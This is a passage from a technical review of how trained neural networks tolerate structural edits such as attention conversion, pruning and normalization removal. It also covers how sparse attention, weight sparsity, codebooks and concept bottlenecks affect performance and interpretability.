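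If the new architecture can represent fewer functions than the old one, its performance may have a ceiling that no schedule can remove. In linear attention, for example, suppose keys have two entries, φ changes nothing, and the table stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1). Both values can be read back exactly. If 9 is then added under (0.6, 0.8), reading with that key gives 0.6 · 5 + 0.8 · 7 + 9 = 17.6 instead of 9. With two-entry keys, the table can keep at most two values fully separate. Forgetting an old value makes room for a new one, but the old value can no longer be read. Converted models' difficulty finding facts in long texts is consistent with this limit.

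A smaller cache can sometimes raise scores. After Łańcucki and colleagues compressed the cache of a small Llama model fourfold, its score on a test of tracking variables through a long text rose from 55.8 to 67.6. They suspect that full attention itself has problems with long texts.

The effects of a poor training recipe are also easy to mistake for a limit on conversion itself. LoLCATs, one of the two earlier conversions with a tolerance of 1.0, started from the same Llama model that Hauzenberger and colleagues used and also combined linear attention with a sliding window. But it trained only a small set of added weights during recovery, and in Hauzenberger and colleagues' tests, training all the weights worked considerably better. Where there is a real limit, engineers can keep some of the original attention. Mamba-in-Llama, another conversion, keeps half of the attention layers.

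## Why do some trained networks tolerate structural changes better than others?

The same edit on the same schedule can damage one network badly and another hardly at all. Most research on what makes a network robust has tested only changes to the values of its weights, and those results apply only partly to structural edits.

### Flat solutions lose less

The curvature formula ½λs² implies that halving the curvature in the direction of a move halves the damage the move does. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining can lower the curvature before anyone knows what the later change will be. They pretrained language models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on new material, such as program code or mathematics. They measured how much the loss on the original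 kind of text rose, which they call forgetting.

One study mainly used Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM), which steers training towards weights where the loss is low in the surrounding area too. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, calculates the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. In a model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM, although both versions learned the code equally well. The advantage remained between models with the same pretraining loss, so slower training alone does not explain it.

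SAM roughly doubles the computation in each step. A higher peak learning rate also helped, and it adds no computation. In a direction with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training cannot settle there. The limit on λ is 2,000 when η = 0.001 and 20,000 when η = 0.0001, though optimizers such as Adam follow this rule only loosely. Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining, as nearly everyone does, therefore lets the model settle into sharper minima. Watts and colleagues got the lowest pretraining loss when they lowered the learning rate over the last 20% of training, but the models forgot least when they lowered it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried.

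Researchers also took OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion using either sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) or the usual method. The SAM version started with a slightly lower benchmark average, 42.9 against 43.2. It then lost 22% to 35% less than the other version after fine-tuning on two mathematics collections and a set of instructions, and 40% less after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Fine-tuning on music data showed no such benefit, and the reason is still unclear.

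The curvature formula usually overestimated the forgetting, especially after long pretraining or with a high learning rate in fine-tuning. But SAM did lower the curvature in the directions that fine-tuning moved the weights, which must be true for the explanation to hold.

### Does longer pretraining make a model fragile?

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion until they trained both to follow instructions. After that, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard question-answering tests. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not see it in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

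In smaller models, the same amount of random noise in the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by

2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The second term is what the feature contributes, and the first is the extra damage that noise can now do. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and adds 0.5 in damage, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.04 and adds 0.1. Late in training only weak features remain, and each one makes the disturbed network worse while still improving the undisturbed one.

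Two later papers attribute rounding error more to the learning rate than to the amount of training text. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) rounded the weights of hundreds of saved checkpoints to 3 or 4 bits. The checkpoints came from models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In the 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3, the rounding error hardly changed over about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply once the rate came down. They also trained their own 160-million-weight model several times, lowering the rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. The final rounding error was similar each time, and the sum of all the curvatures rose when the error did.

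Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same pattern for forgetting. Once SmolLM3's learning rate fell during pretraining, the model began to forget much more when fine-tuned. They describe the evidence as correlational.

The length of training may still matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models, and the ones trained longer were still more sensitive. But a longer run with the usual schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of training length from that of low learning rates. The practical advice is similar either way. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models whose learning rate was lowered only moderately, or not at all, often did as well or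 better after fine-tuning, despite looking worse before it.

Rofin and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning learning rate. Among models that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at a lower rate kept more of their earlier abilities. This seems to conflict with the pruning experiments of Renda and colleagues, in which a high rate gave the best recovery. Perhaps a lightly edited network does best when retrained at a low rate, while a heavily pruned one needs large weight changes whatever the rate.

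### Weight decay and the ability to learn

A damaged network also has to learn something new, because its remaining parts must take over from the missing ones. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied this ability, which they call plasticity and define as how well a model performs on a new task after fine-tuning for it. They pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero.

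The usual strength of weight decay is 0.1. Models that had seen 20 tokens per weight performed best on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning when it was 1.0, and one that had seen 140 did best at 0.3. This last model had its lowest pretraining loss, 2.609, with a weight decay of 0.1, but gave noticeably better results after fine-tuning with 0.3 and 1.0, where its pretraining losses were 2.621 and 2.706. Han and colleagues suggest some possible reasons, including less overfitting to the pretraining text and internal representations from which a simple classifier can more easily identify topic and sentiment.

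A model that takes in new data easily might also overwrite old knowledge easily. Stronger weight decay doesn't necessarily have this drawback, since Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that it reduced rounding error among models of similar loss, though less than a higher learning rate did. Recovery from a structural edit needs both plasticity and retention, and these experiments did not measure them together in an edited network.

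### From weight changes to structural edits

Fine-tuning, rounding and noise change a network's weights but not its structure. Pruning individual weights is the structural edit most like them, because it moves the network to another point on the same loss landscape. Flat directions in that landscape also determine how much a single cut can remove. *Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) tested whether flatness helps models tolerate pruning by fine-tuning pretrained language models with and without SAM, then removing individual weights or whole structures. It concludes that SAM makes models more compressible. Watts and colleagues left pruning to future work, so their results on flatter pretraining don't yet cover it.

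Flatness can mislead even for pruning. Consider a network with two weights and the loss

½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs and a loss of 0. The largest curvature is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, but removing w₁ raises the loss to 0.5 in both cases. In the second setting, w₁ is ten times as large and the curvature in its direction is a hundredth as large. These differences cancel because the increase in loss is proportional to the curvature times the square of the distance. The effect of the edit therefore depends only on the distance moved and the curvature in that direction.

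Replacing a component is less like a weight change. For example, freezing the scale of a LayerNorm has the same effect as multiplying its weights γ by σ/σ̄. In the earlier 1,000-token example, that factor is 0.99 for ordinary tokens and 9.9 for the first one. A flat model should easily tolerate a 1% change in γ. But no single change to γ could reproduce the whole edit, because the factor differs between tokens, and a tenfold change is far outside the range in which the curvature formula is reliable. Flatness should therefore help with the part of an edit that resembles a small change in the weights, but may do little for the rest.

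### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing parts of trained networks shows that they have spare capacity, but not everywhere. *Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (2025) reports that sensitivity to pruning is roughly U-shaped across the layers of a language model, with the first and last layers the most sensitive. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), removing one layer at a time also had the strongest effects at the two ends. Spare capacity can run out suddenly. In *Six Layers Less* (2026), removing seven layers from Whisper, a speech recognition model, increased errors 2.6 times as much as removing six, even with the best choice of seventh layer.

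Part of this tolerance comes from later layers, which can compensate for a missing component without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They disabled the attention part of one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave for a different statement. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the resulting drop in the preferred token's logit.

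Some of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit and now lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to a logit and a later layer subtracts 0.7 in response. If the attention layer is removed, the later layer no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This looks like repair, but no backup component has taken over the attention layer's role.

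Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and erratic, ranging for the same head from almost nothing on one token to more than the head's original contribution on another. Normalization accounted for perhaps 30% of it. Disabling a head usually makes the residual stream slightly smaller, so the final normalization layer divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything else. If the stream shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 grows to 15.3, which offsets 0.3 of the head's lost contribution. A GPT-2 model without its final normalization layer should lack this source of compensation, though neither study tested one.

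Self-repair is weak evidence about recoverability because both studies measured only what a component adds directly to the next-token scores, and neither retrained the damaged network. Retraining also has to include layers well beyond the damaged one. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) reports that after a layer of the image classifier VGG-16 was pruned, retraining only the neighbouring layers brought accuracy to 57.9%, while retraining every layer brought it to 67%. When one layer adapts, the input to the next one changes, so that layer has to adapt too.

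### What can be measured before an edit?

Flatness takes the least compute to measure. Rofin and colleagues add random noise to the weights and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. They checked this measure against the true curvature in a model with 14 million weights. Across checkpoints of larger models, this divergence rose with forgetting, but they did not test it on structural edits. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, a July 2026 summary of their work, Han, Bordt and colleagues still list finding a measure of plasticity that takes little compute as an open question.

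Another option is to make a trial edit and see how much the loss rises. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* tested this with 37,000 trained models. For each network, it compared many random cuts of the same size to check whether those with the lowest loss before retraining were also the best afterwards. It counted the method as valid if the rank correlation was above 0.2, which requires only 60% of pairs to be in the right order. The method failed this test even on networks as small as ResNet-56, an image classifier with under a million weights.

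Yet Paul and colleagues sized their cuts so that loss rose only negligibly, and this worked well. A negligible rise therefore seems to be a good sign, while a large one is little help in predicting recovery. A small trial can also miss a sudden limit, as a test that removed only six of Whisper's layers would have.

Salim and colleagues offer a different warning sign, a large shift in which parts of the network matter most. They ranked the attention heads and feed-forward channels of Llama models by importance before and after pruning. The correlation between the rankings was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10% removed but only 0.69 to 0.77 with 50% removed, and parts of medium importance moved the most. A large shift suggests that the original scores are no longer safe to use for further cuts. It is not yet known whether the shift predicts final performance.

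A third possibility is to retrain the edited network briefly and look for an error barrier between it and the original. Paul and colleagues measured barriers after full retraining, and some of the barriers they found came with no loss of accuracy, so their results don't show whether this would work. The test is also hard to apply to replacements, because a blend of the two sets of weights has to run in one structure or the other, and the original weights may not work in the new one.

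The best-supported way to predict how well a network will tolerate an edit is still to make the full edit and retrain briefly. For pruned networks, a tenth of the full retraining worked well. Much shorter trials, like Unlu's 16 steps, can be misleading. But even a tenth of the retraining can take a lot of compute. For the Llama model that Xu and colleagues narrowed, it would have meant training on 5 billion tokens for every candidate edit.

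## Can a pretrained model be given an interpretable structure and keep its abilities?

Some researchers edit a model's structure to make it easier to understand. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things (polysemanticity). The leading explanation, superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Attention heads also draw on many tokens at once, and normalization makes the effect of each part depend on the size of everything else in the residual stream. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, small groups of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour, but in an ordinary model even a simple task can involve hundreds of parts.

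Changing the structure in one place can move the problem elsewhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example called SoLU, an activation function that multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share of the layer. In a layer of two neurons with values of 4 and 2, the shares are 88% and 12%, so the new values are 3.52 and 0.24. This widens the gap between strong and weak neurons, and with SoLU more neurons came to represent a single concept. But the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, and the next normalization layer could amplify them again.

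### Cutting attention connections under a loss limit

The most direct attempt to make a pretrained model's attention readable comes from Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They add a mask that can switch off each connection between two tokens:

output for token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · sᵢⱼ · vⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the usual share of attention that token i gives to token j, and vⱼ is the value it copies. The mask Aᵢⱼ is either 0 or 1, drawn at random with

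probability that Aᵢⱼ is 1 = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where q and k are the usual query and key, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The mask needs no new weights, so the pretrained ones fit straight into the new structure. A random choice between 0 and 1 has no slope, so training uses a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradients.

Suppose a query and three keys give products of 8, 0 and −8. GPT-2 divides these by 8 before calculating the attention shares, which are 67%, 24% and 9%. The mask uses the undivided products, so it keeps the first connection almost always, the second connection half the time and the third almost never. The shares are not rescaled after masking, so if only the first connection remains, the head copies 67% of the first value and nothing else. If the mask removes every connection, the head attends to nothing, which ordinary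 attention does not allow.

Training then minimises the expected number of connections, subject to a limit on the loss:

minimise Σ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) subject to loss ≤ τ

The sum runs over all pairs of tokens, heads and layers, and τ is a target set close to the original model's loss. In practice, training minimises

number of connections + λ · (loss − τ)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. When the loss is below the target, λ falls, so removing connections matters more. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and training concentrates on repairing the model. For example, with a step size of 0.1 for λ, a loss of 3.48 and a target of 3.50, the simplest update lowers λ by 0.002 per step.

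This amounts to a gradual schedule that slows down whenever the model's loss rises. Most of the schedules for GPT-2's normalization layers and for pruning followed a fixed timetable instead. During the training of OLMo-7B, the loss spiked after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to remove connections eased automatically until the loss recovered. The OpenAI Five team had done something similar by hand when they reversed a change to the game and tried again more slowly.

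| | GPT-2 Small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the edit | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training steps | 1.2 million | 400,000 |
| Time on one H100 processor | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible connections in a text of 64 tokens, since each token can attend to itself and the tokens before it. Keeping 0.22% leaves four or five. In OLMo, keeping 0.44% leaves a little over one connection per token. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks, even though Draye and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights.

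Making GPT-2 sparse probably hurt its performance more than the table shows. The table compares the sparse model with the original, but in the normalization experiments, 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 Small's loss by 0.09. A dense GPT-2 given the same additional training as the sparse one might therefore have performed much better than it. This matters less for OLMo, whose additional training used the data it was pretrained on.

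In a smaller test with the right control, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the same 5 billion tokens, with texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its connections and had a similar loss. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, the dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse one scored 91.9% and 92.2%. They call this result preliminary, but it suggests that the method doesn't depend on the texts being short.

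#### Would an abrupt cut have failed?

A common alternative, top-k attention, keeps only the k largest attention scores for each token. Draye and colleagues write that imposing this on a trained model "directly breaks model performance", but they give no measurement. They also don't report results for a top-k model given the same amount of recovery training. That would be the relevant comparison, because many edits in the pruning literature severely reduce performance at first but give acceptable results after retraining.

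Their stronger objection is that top-k gives every token the same number of connections, while the learned mask can give one token several and another none. Even k = 1 would leave 64 of GPT-2's 2,080 connections per head, or 3.1%, about 14 times as many as the mask left. An abrupt edit with recovery training might preserve the loss, but top-k could not produce the mask's structure.

Their method also begins with a small abrupt change, because the mask is active from the first step and removes some connections before training has removed any. In the example above, the third token loses its 9% share almost every time. Adding a large positive number inside σ would open every gate at the start, so that inserting the mask would barely change what the model computes. Draye and colleagues found this unnecessary because the models recovered within a few steps.

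#### Smaller circuits

The edit was meant to make the model more interpretable, and the researchers measured interpretability in several ways. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated sequence of letters. The researchers ranked the attention heads by how much each affected the answer, then froze all but the highest-ranked ones. It took 61 heads to explain 90% of the model's preference for the correct letter in the original GPT-2, but only 9 in the sparse one. The 9 heads also had a cleaner attention pattern, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

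Across several other tasks, such as working out which of two people receives a gift, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Some of the reduction in connections is automatic, because a connection that the mask has removed cannot be part of a circuit. The reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation has become more concentrated, although some heads in the sparse model are almost entirely inactive.

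They also traced how attention carries concepts from one token to another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the link between the features for "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Because the inactive connections contribute exactly zero, analyzing a prompt took minutes instead of hours.

In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token almost disappeared from the sixth layer onwards. Ordinary heads may attend heavily to this token because their attention weights must add up to one even when there is nothing useful to copy. A mask removes the need to put the spare attention there.

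### What became easier without normalization

Removing normalization from GPT-2 changes a different part of the model, and the gain in interpretability was uneven. Baroni and colleagues removed normalization layer by layer from the smallest GPT-2, then tested two common methods of analysis on the resulting model.

Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct contribution to the next token's score. Computing it exactly requires removing the head's output just before the final normalization layer and recalculating the score. The usual shortcut keeps the old scale σ, although removing the head would change it.

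Suppose the contributions in the residual stream add up to 30 in favour of the correct token and σ is 10, so the logit is 3. One head contributes 5 of the 30. If removing it also lowers σ to 9, the new logit is 25/9, or 2.78, and the head's true effect is 0.22. The shortcut gives 5/10, or 0.5, more than twice as much. If σ were fixed at 10, both methods would give 0.5.

In the original GPT-2, the average error of the shortcut was 49% of the average true effect. It was 58% in the control model, which had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization. In the model without normalization it was exactly 0, but that follows from the algebra. The informative figure is the 49%, which shows how inaccurate the shortcut is for an ordinary GPT-2. The same change of scale causes part of the apparent self-repair that Rushing and Nanda found after disabling a head.

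The other method, attribution patching, did not improve. It approximates activation patching, a slower test in which researchers take an internal value from the model's run on one prompt, insert it into the run on another, and see how the output changes. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between the two values by the slope of the output with respect to that value, so it can estimate the effect of every swap from a few runs. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes nearly linearly with the value.

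Many researchers had blamed normalization for its errors. Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts about gifts between named people. They scored each layer, with positive scores meaning smaller errors without normalization. The average score was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so they found no sign of improvement. Attention shares and the feed-forward activation functions also make the output nonlinear, and removing normalization left them in place.

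Removing normalization also made the models overconfident, which is not apparent from the small rise in loss. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, as if the model were choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens instead of 17. This is a serious drawback for someone who wants to study how a model expresses uncertainty.

### Sparse weights from the start

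Sparse attention limits which tokens exchange information, but each head and neuron can still combine hundreds of inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They trained these models from scratch on Python code, so the results show how much sparsity can help when a model doesn't have to preserve an earlier solution.

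The researchers compared models on 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still perform the task when they replaced every other part's output with its average. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one.

One of the tasks is closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model does this with only nine connections. An early feed-forward layer produces one signal that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

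Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. To decide how many brackets to close, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, so the model should lose track of nesting in long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new behavior is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit alone.

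#### How quickly did the weights become sparse?

After each training step, the researchers keep only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The number of nonzero weights allowed falls linearly over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. Unlike in ordinary pruning, a zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the optimizer still computes updates for it.

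The linear schedule becomes abrupt at the end. For a final density of 0.1%, the density is 50% halfway through the reduction period and still 1.1% when 99% of the period has passed. The last 1% of the period then removes about nine-tenths of the remaining weights. The language-model pruning experiments suggest that removing such a large share so late is harmful, but here removed weights can return, and half of the training is left after the reduction ends.

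Gao and colleagues found that starting with a dense network and gradually making it sparse brought no benefit unless they adjusted the learning rate to match the sparsity. They multiply the rate by one over the square root of the number of nonzero weights, so cutting those weights a thousandfold raises this factor about 32 times.

Gao and colleagues say that a long transition helps training substantially, but also that schedules that became sparse within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. Because of a programming error, the token embeddings, the final map and the biases went from dense to sparse over relatively few steps in the middle of training, while the other weights followed the slow schedule. Correcting the error made the models very slightly worse in both ability and interpretability, so they left it in. A slow change evidently had no advantage, at least for these parts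 of the network.

#### Why not make an existing model this sparse?

Gao and colleagues did not try to convert a dense pretrained model into a sparse one of this kind. The pruning results make this look very difficult. LLaMA-2-7B lost much of its ability at 90% sparsity even when pruned gradually, and a density of 0.1% would leave a hundredth as many weights.

Training a weight-sparse model from scratch also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense one of similar ability, partly because current processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. For a fixed total size, more sparsity makes the model easier to interpret but less capable. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both interpretability and capability, though Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

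*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether people could explain a weight-sparse transformer one weight at a time. Most of the weights are zero and need no explanation. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed the test, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### Leaving the dense model as it is

Another approach avoids the risk of damaging the dense model by building a separate, interpretable model to pair with it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one and connected the two with small modules called bridges. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, one bridge converts the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse.

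The training loss rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also compares the dense model's predictions with those of hybrids of the dense and sparse models, in which one handles the first layers and the other handles the rest. Eight parts could be combined in 2⁸, or 256, ways, so training uses only hybrids that switch models once. *BERT-of-Theseus* also trained on hybrids of an old and a new model, but there the new parts eventually replaced the old ones, whereas here the dense model stays in use.

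Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single-quote mark. Changing a signal for lines of code that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used dense models with only four layers, and they describe the results as preliminary. An appealing next step would be to train the sparse model only on a narrow type of behaviour, such as deception, so that it doesn't have to reproduce everything the dense model can do.

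#### Sparse dictionaries

A more common kind of partner is a sparse dictionary, a large collection of directions of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's values from such a dictionary. A transcoder learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Barez and colleagues explain that the analysis tool Circuit Tracer replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders and keeps the original attention. This creates a simplified copy for analysis and leaves the model that people use unchanged.

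Normally, nobody knows the true units in a layer, so it is hard to tell whether a dictionary has found them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) solved this problem in *Sparse Transformer* by training a small model whose units are known. Each of its feed-forward layers has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active ones for each token. They trained both kinds of dictionary on one of these layers, with the correct number of units and the correct sparsity.

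The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of 1%, compared with 3.8% for the autoencoder. But its closest matches to the true output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 (an angle of about 45 degrees), compared with 0.47 (about 62 degrees) for the autoencoder. A dictionary can thus reproduce a layer's behaviour almost perfectly and still represent its parts rather inaccurately. There is no obvious reason to expect a better match in a large model, where the right number of units is unknown.

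The sparse layer was much more interpretable than a dense one. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what activates each of 100 neurons, then use that description to guess which of 20 new examples would activate it. The guesses were 86.6% correct for the sparse model and 60.5% correct for a dense model with the same loss. Chance is 50%. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so most of the gain comes from sparsity, not width.

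The sparse layers are eight times as wide as those of the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without changing the loss requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide. They also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron came to mix about 150 sparse neurons. They did not try converting a dense layer into a sparse one, which would require separating such mixtures, probably by making the layer much wider first.

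### Forcing information through readable codes

A bottleneck changes the pretrained model itself, because later layers receive only what passes through it. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) places one after each attention head or feed-forward part. Each bottleneck compares the part's output with a codebook of about 10,000 learned lists of numbers, called codes, and passes on the sum of the k most similar codes. With k = 8, a codebook can transmit at most 91 bits per token, compared with 16,384 bits for an ordinary list of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision.

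Tamkin and colleagues inserted the codebooks into pretrained models and fine-tuned both together. They don't describe a gradual transition or compare different schedules. The table shows their results for a language model with 410 million weights. All models in the table were fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| 410 million weights, no codebooks | 2.41 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, 64 codes active | 2.55 |
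| Codebooks on feed-forward parts, 16 groups with 64 codes active in each | 2.57 |
| 160 million weights, no codebooks | 2.72 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, 8 codes active | 2.74 |
| Codebooks on feed-forward parts, 100 codes active | 3.03 |

The tightest attention bottleneck worsened the model's score by 0.33, leaving it slightly worse than an unmodified model less than half its size. Allowing more codes reversed more than half of this decline but made each token harder to explain. A gate that gradually shifted from the original values to the codes might have helped, but the 91-bit limit is severe, so part of the decline is probably unavoidable.

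The edit clearly depended on the pretrained weights and on letting them adapt. With codebooks on its attention heads, the 410-million-weight model predicted 46.2% of tokens correctly. The same structure reached 38.5% from random weights and 31.2% when only the codebooks could train. (Tamkin and colleagues did not tune each version separately, so the exact gaps are uncertain.)

Their most careful test of interpretability used an artificial task, in which a network predicts a path through 100 numbered states. Codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neurons. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another changed the network's predictions accordingly. But this network, the most readable version, used one code at a time and produced valid steps only 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the original. With 128 codes active,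 the network produced valid steps 95.8% of the time.

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises codebooks for slowing the model and for relying mainly on qualitative judgments of interpretability. The first criticism is fair, since the larger language model ran at about half its normal speed even with a fast search method. The second is too strong given the precision tests and code-swapping experiments, though many of the examples from ordinary language are anecdotal.

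#### Concepts with names

Researchers learn what a code means only after training, by looking at what activates it. In a concept bottleneck, they assign meanings in advance, so that one number might stand for negative sentiment and another for sport. Someone can then change a number and expect a specific change in the output. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports performance within 1% of ordinary language models, and uses the concepts to reduce toxic output and make a model disregard a chosen concept. The loss in performance is much smaller than with codebooks, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

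Pretrained image generators can also be given a concept bottleneck. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes two methods that train 4 to 15 times faster than the previous approach and improve the ability to steer the images by 25% on average. Steering tests whether the concepts affect the output, but it doesn't show that they account for everything the generator does.

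*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling-8B, the largest model with built-in concepts, which was designed with them from the beginning. It performs competitively for the amount of computation used in its pretraining. When its developers later trained it for conversation, they tried only to preserve the concepts' role, but the concepts came to account for a larger share of the output and matched their intended meanings better. The developers don't understand why. An interpretable structure can evidently survive further training if the training continues to enforce it. The Steerling-8B results don't show whether an 8-billion-weight model could acquire the same structure after ordinary pretraining.

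### When is a model more interpretable?

These studies measure interpretability in such different ways that nobody can rank the edits by how much they gained. Barez and colleagues propose five common criteria:

- Faithfulness means that the importance a method assigns to a part matches the part's real effect.
- Completeness is the share of the behaviour that the explanation covers.
- Stability means that the explanation doesn't depend on random seeds or wording.
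- Causal validity means that the behaviour fails without the identified parts and works with them alone.
- Human interpretability means that people can use the explanation, for instance to predict what the model will do.

Baroni and colleagues improved faithfulness for one method but not another. Draye and colleagues mainly tested whether a few heads are enough to produce a behaviour, and Tamkin and colleagues tested whether changing a code has the expected effect. None of them measured whether people could predict the edited model's behaviour better than the original's. Smaller circuits should make this easier, but Gao and colleagues caution that circuit size is only a proxy. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

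## Does a recovered loss mean that the learned mechanisms survived?

A recovered loss shows that an edited network predicts ordinary text about as well as before, on average. Its individual predictions may still have changed. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at two positions has an average loss of 0.69, and so does one that gives it 0.9 at the first position and 0.28 at the second. Even two networks that make the same prediction for every token may compute it differently, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods.

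### Neurons that kept their weights but lost their effect

When Baroni and colleagues removed GPT-2's normalization, the loss nearly recovered, but a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer, called confidence neurons, stopped working. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect which token the model prefers, because they write to the residual stream in directions that the final map to token scores almost ignores. In an ordinary GPT-2, their output still has an effect because it lengthens the residual vector, which makes the final normalization layer divide everything by a larger number.

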